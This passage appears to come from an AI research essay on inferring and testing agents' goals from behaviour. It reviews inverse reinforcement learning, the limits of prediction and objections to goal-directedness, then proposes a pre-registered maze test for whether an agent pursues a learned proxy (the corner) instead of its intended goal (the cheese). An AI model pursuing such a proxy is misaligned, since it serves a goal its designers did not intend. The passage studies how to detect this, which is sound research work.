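Inferring a reward from behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) studies how an experimenter can narrow down the possible rewards by choosing environments. Some differences between rewards never affect behaviour, such as whether the cheese is worth one point or ten. Others, such as whether the reward is for reaching the corner or reaching the cheese, make no difference in the environments observed so far but would lead to different behaviour elsewhere.

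After each experiment, the experimenter keeps only the rewards that fit everything observed so far. Moving the cheese out of the corner removes one of the two candidate rewards, which more mazes with the cheese in the corner would not do. If the experimenter can use only certain environments, trying all of them gives the most information. According to *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), most earlier work on inferring rewards had used data from a single fixed environment.

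Arghal and colleagues point out that identifying a goal this way requires assuming that the agent sees everything relevant, pursues its reward optimally and generalizes perfectly to new environments. These strong assumptions are unlikely to hold for language models, and the edited Atari games show how badly the last one can fail for other networks. The method also assumes that the agent has a reward. It can show that a reward for reaching the corner fits the agent's behavior better than a reward for reaching the cheese, but it doesn't compare either with a lookup table.

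Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, show that even an optimal agent with a known goal can be unpredictable in a new environment. They assume that it chooses using an internal model of the world and that this model correctly predicts the effect of every decision in training. In their example, an AI system chooses between two treatments, and blood pressure also affects the result. It then has to treat patients who take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at one level. Two internal models fit all the training data but favour different treatments for the new patients:

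| Average result, from 0 to 1 | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Training patients | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| New patients, one possible model | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| New patients, another possible model | 0.8 | 0.4 |

Bellot and colleagues work out when an observer can rule out a choice anyway. If the observer has no other information about the patient, treatment A can be ruled out in favour of B when

P(z | B) × E(Y | z, B) > P(z | A) × E(Y | z, A) + 1 − P(z | A)

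Here z is the blood pressure that the second drug produces, P is the share of training patients who already had it, and E is their average result. The left side is the worst that B could do for the new patients, and the right side is the best that A could do. In the example, 40% of training patients had this blood pressure, so the sides are 0.4 and 0.8 and the observer can't rule out A. If their average results stayed the same, the share would have to exceed two thirds to rule out A.

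As the share approaches zero, the left side approaches 0 and the right side approaches 1. An obstacle of a kind absent from training is a comparable case, because the agent's earlier behaviour provides no direct evidence about what it expects to happen there. An agent that wants to reach the corner might avoid a pool of water or try to walk through it. To predict which, a tester needs to know something about the agent's beliefs as well as its goal. The tester can therefore predict less from training alone, but separate trials with water could provide the missing evidence.

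### Whether there is a goal to find

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) raise a more basic objection in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, arguing that measures of goal-directedness describe how well a formal model fits a system, not an objective property of it. A mouse that goes to a piece of cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or cheese only when it is hungry. The same behaviour fits all these goals, and each added condition creates another. It might even find the cheese just by looking for something yellow.

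Situations in which random and purposeful behaviour look the same are less of a problem for detour tests, because a tester can avoid them. In one example, a black hole replaces the cheese and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it moves. The problem of specifying the goal is harder to avoid, but a test only has to distinguish between the descriptions that matter for the question. For the maze agent, those are reaching the corner and reaching the cheese, so the tester can place the cheese away from the corner.

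Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that researchers can find goals inside networks. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and gave the raw weights to a classifier, which could not tell the tasks apart better than chance. But this experiment tested only the raw weights. In the Sokoban, maze and taxi studies, researchers edited the networks' activity instead, and this changed where the agents went.

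I don't think Rajcic and Søgaard's objection makes every ascription of a goal equally good. Once a tester has stated a goal and a rival description, anyone can calculate which one predicts the behaviour better. The result applies only to those two descriptions, and another could later turn out to predict the behaviour better than either. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that such measures can be useful if researchers state their assumptions and use them in suitable settings.

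### Requirements for a diagnostic test

These arguments lead to six requirements for testing whether an agent keeps pursuing a proxy past a new obstacle:

- Another route to the proxy stays open. Without one, as in mazes with no loops, even a perfect planner fails. The route should also begin by leading away from the proxy, so that a compass can't find it.
- The obstacle is of a kind the agent never met in training. Otherwise it may have learned how to get round it while pursuing the intended goal.
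- A control shows that the agent can recognize the obstacle and get round it. Without this, a failure could mean that it lacks either the ability or the goal.
- The proxy and the intended goal require different moves. If one route leads to both, taking it doesn't show which one the agent is after.
- The goal has to beat a strong rival that doesn't mention a goal, such as a wall-following rule or a table of learned responses. Beating random movement is too easy.
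- The tester writes down the predictions before seeing the results.

Suppose a maze agent has learned to go to the corner instead of the cheese. The tester places it at a junction with three exits. The most direct way to the corner is flooded, and water was never part of training. A second exit first leads away from the corner but eventually reaches it, while the third leads only to the cheese. The main accounts then make different predictions:

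| Account of the agent | Predicted exit |
|---|---|
| Searches for a route to the corner | The long way round |
| Searches for a route to the cheese | The way to the cheese |
| Heads straight for the corner | The flooded way |
| Follows the wall on one side | Changes when the tester mirrors the maze |

An agent that searches for the corner but doesn't recognize water would also choose the flooded exit. The control should therefore use similar mazes with the cheese in the corner, as in training. If the agent goes around the water there, it can recognize and avoid water, and the mazes with separate targets can show which target it pursues. The tester should freeze the agent's weights and clear its memory between trials so that it doesn't learn to avoid water during the control.

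The agent also needs a way to detect that water blocks its path. If it can't tell by looking, it may have to try the flooded exit once and remember that the attempt failed. An agent without memory, like the original maze agent, might keep walking into the water, so a version with memory would be a better test subject.

Choosing the rival is harder. One option is to train a second network, without reward, to copy the agent's actions in the training mazes, and see what it does at the flooded junction. But the copy might learn to search for the corner too. It would then predict the agent's moves just as well, but that wouldn't show that the agent has no goal. Simple rules are easier to interpret, though they may leave out the response the agent learned. Using several rivals of both kinds would at least show how much the result depends on the choice.

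Writing down the predictions beforehand prevents the tester from adjusting the goal to fit the result. Otherwise, someone could say that an agent that stops at the water only wanted to be near the corner, or that one that wanders off wanted to explore. MacDermott and colleagues note an extreme version of this problem: any deterministic policy is maximally goal-directed towards taking its own actions. The tester should therefore fix the goal, the rival explanations, the expected error rates and the number of mazes before the first trial.
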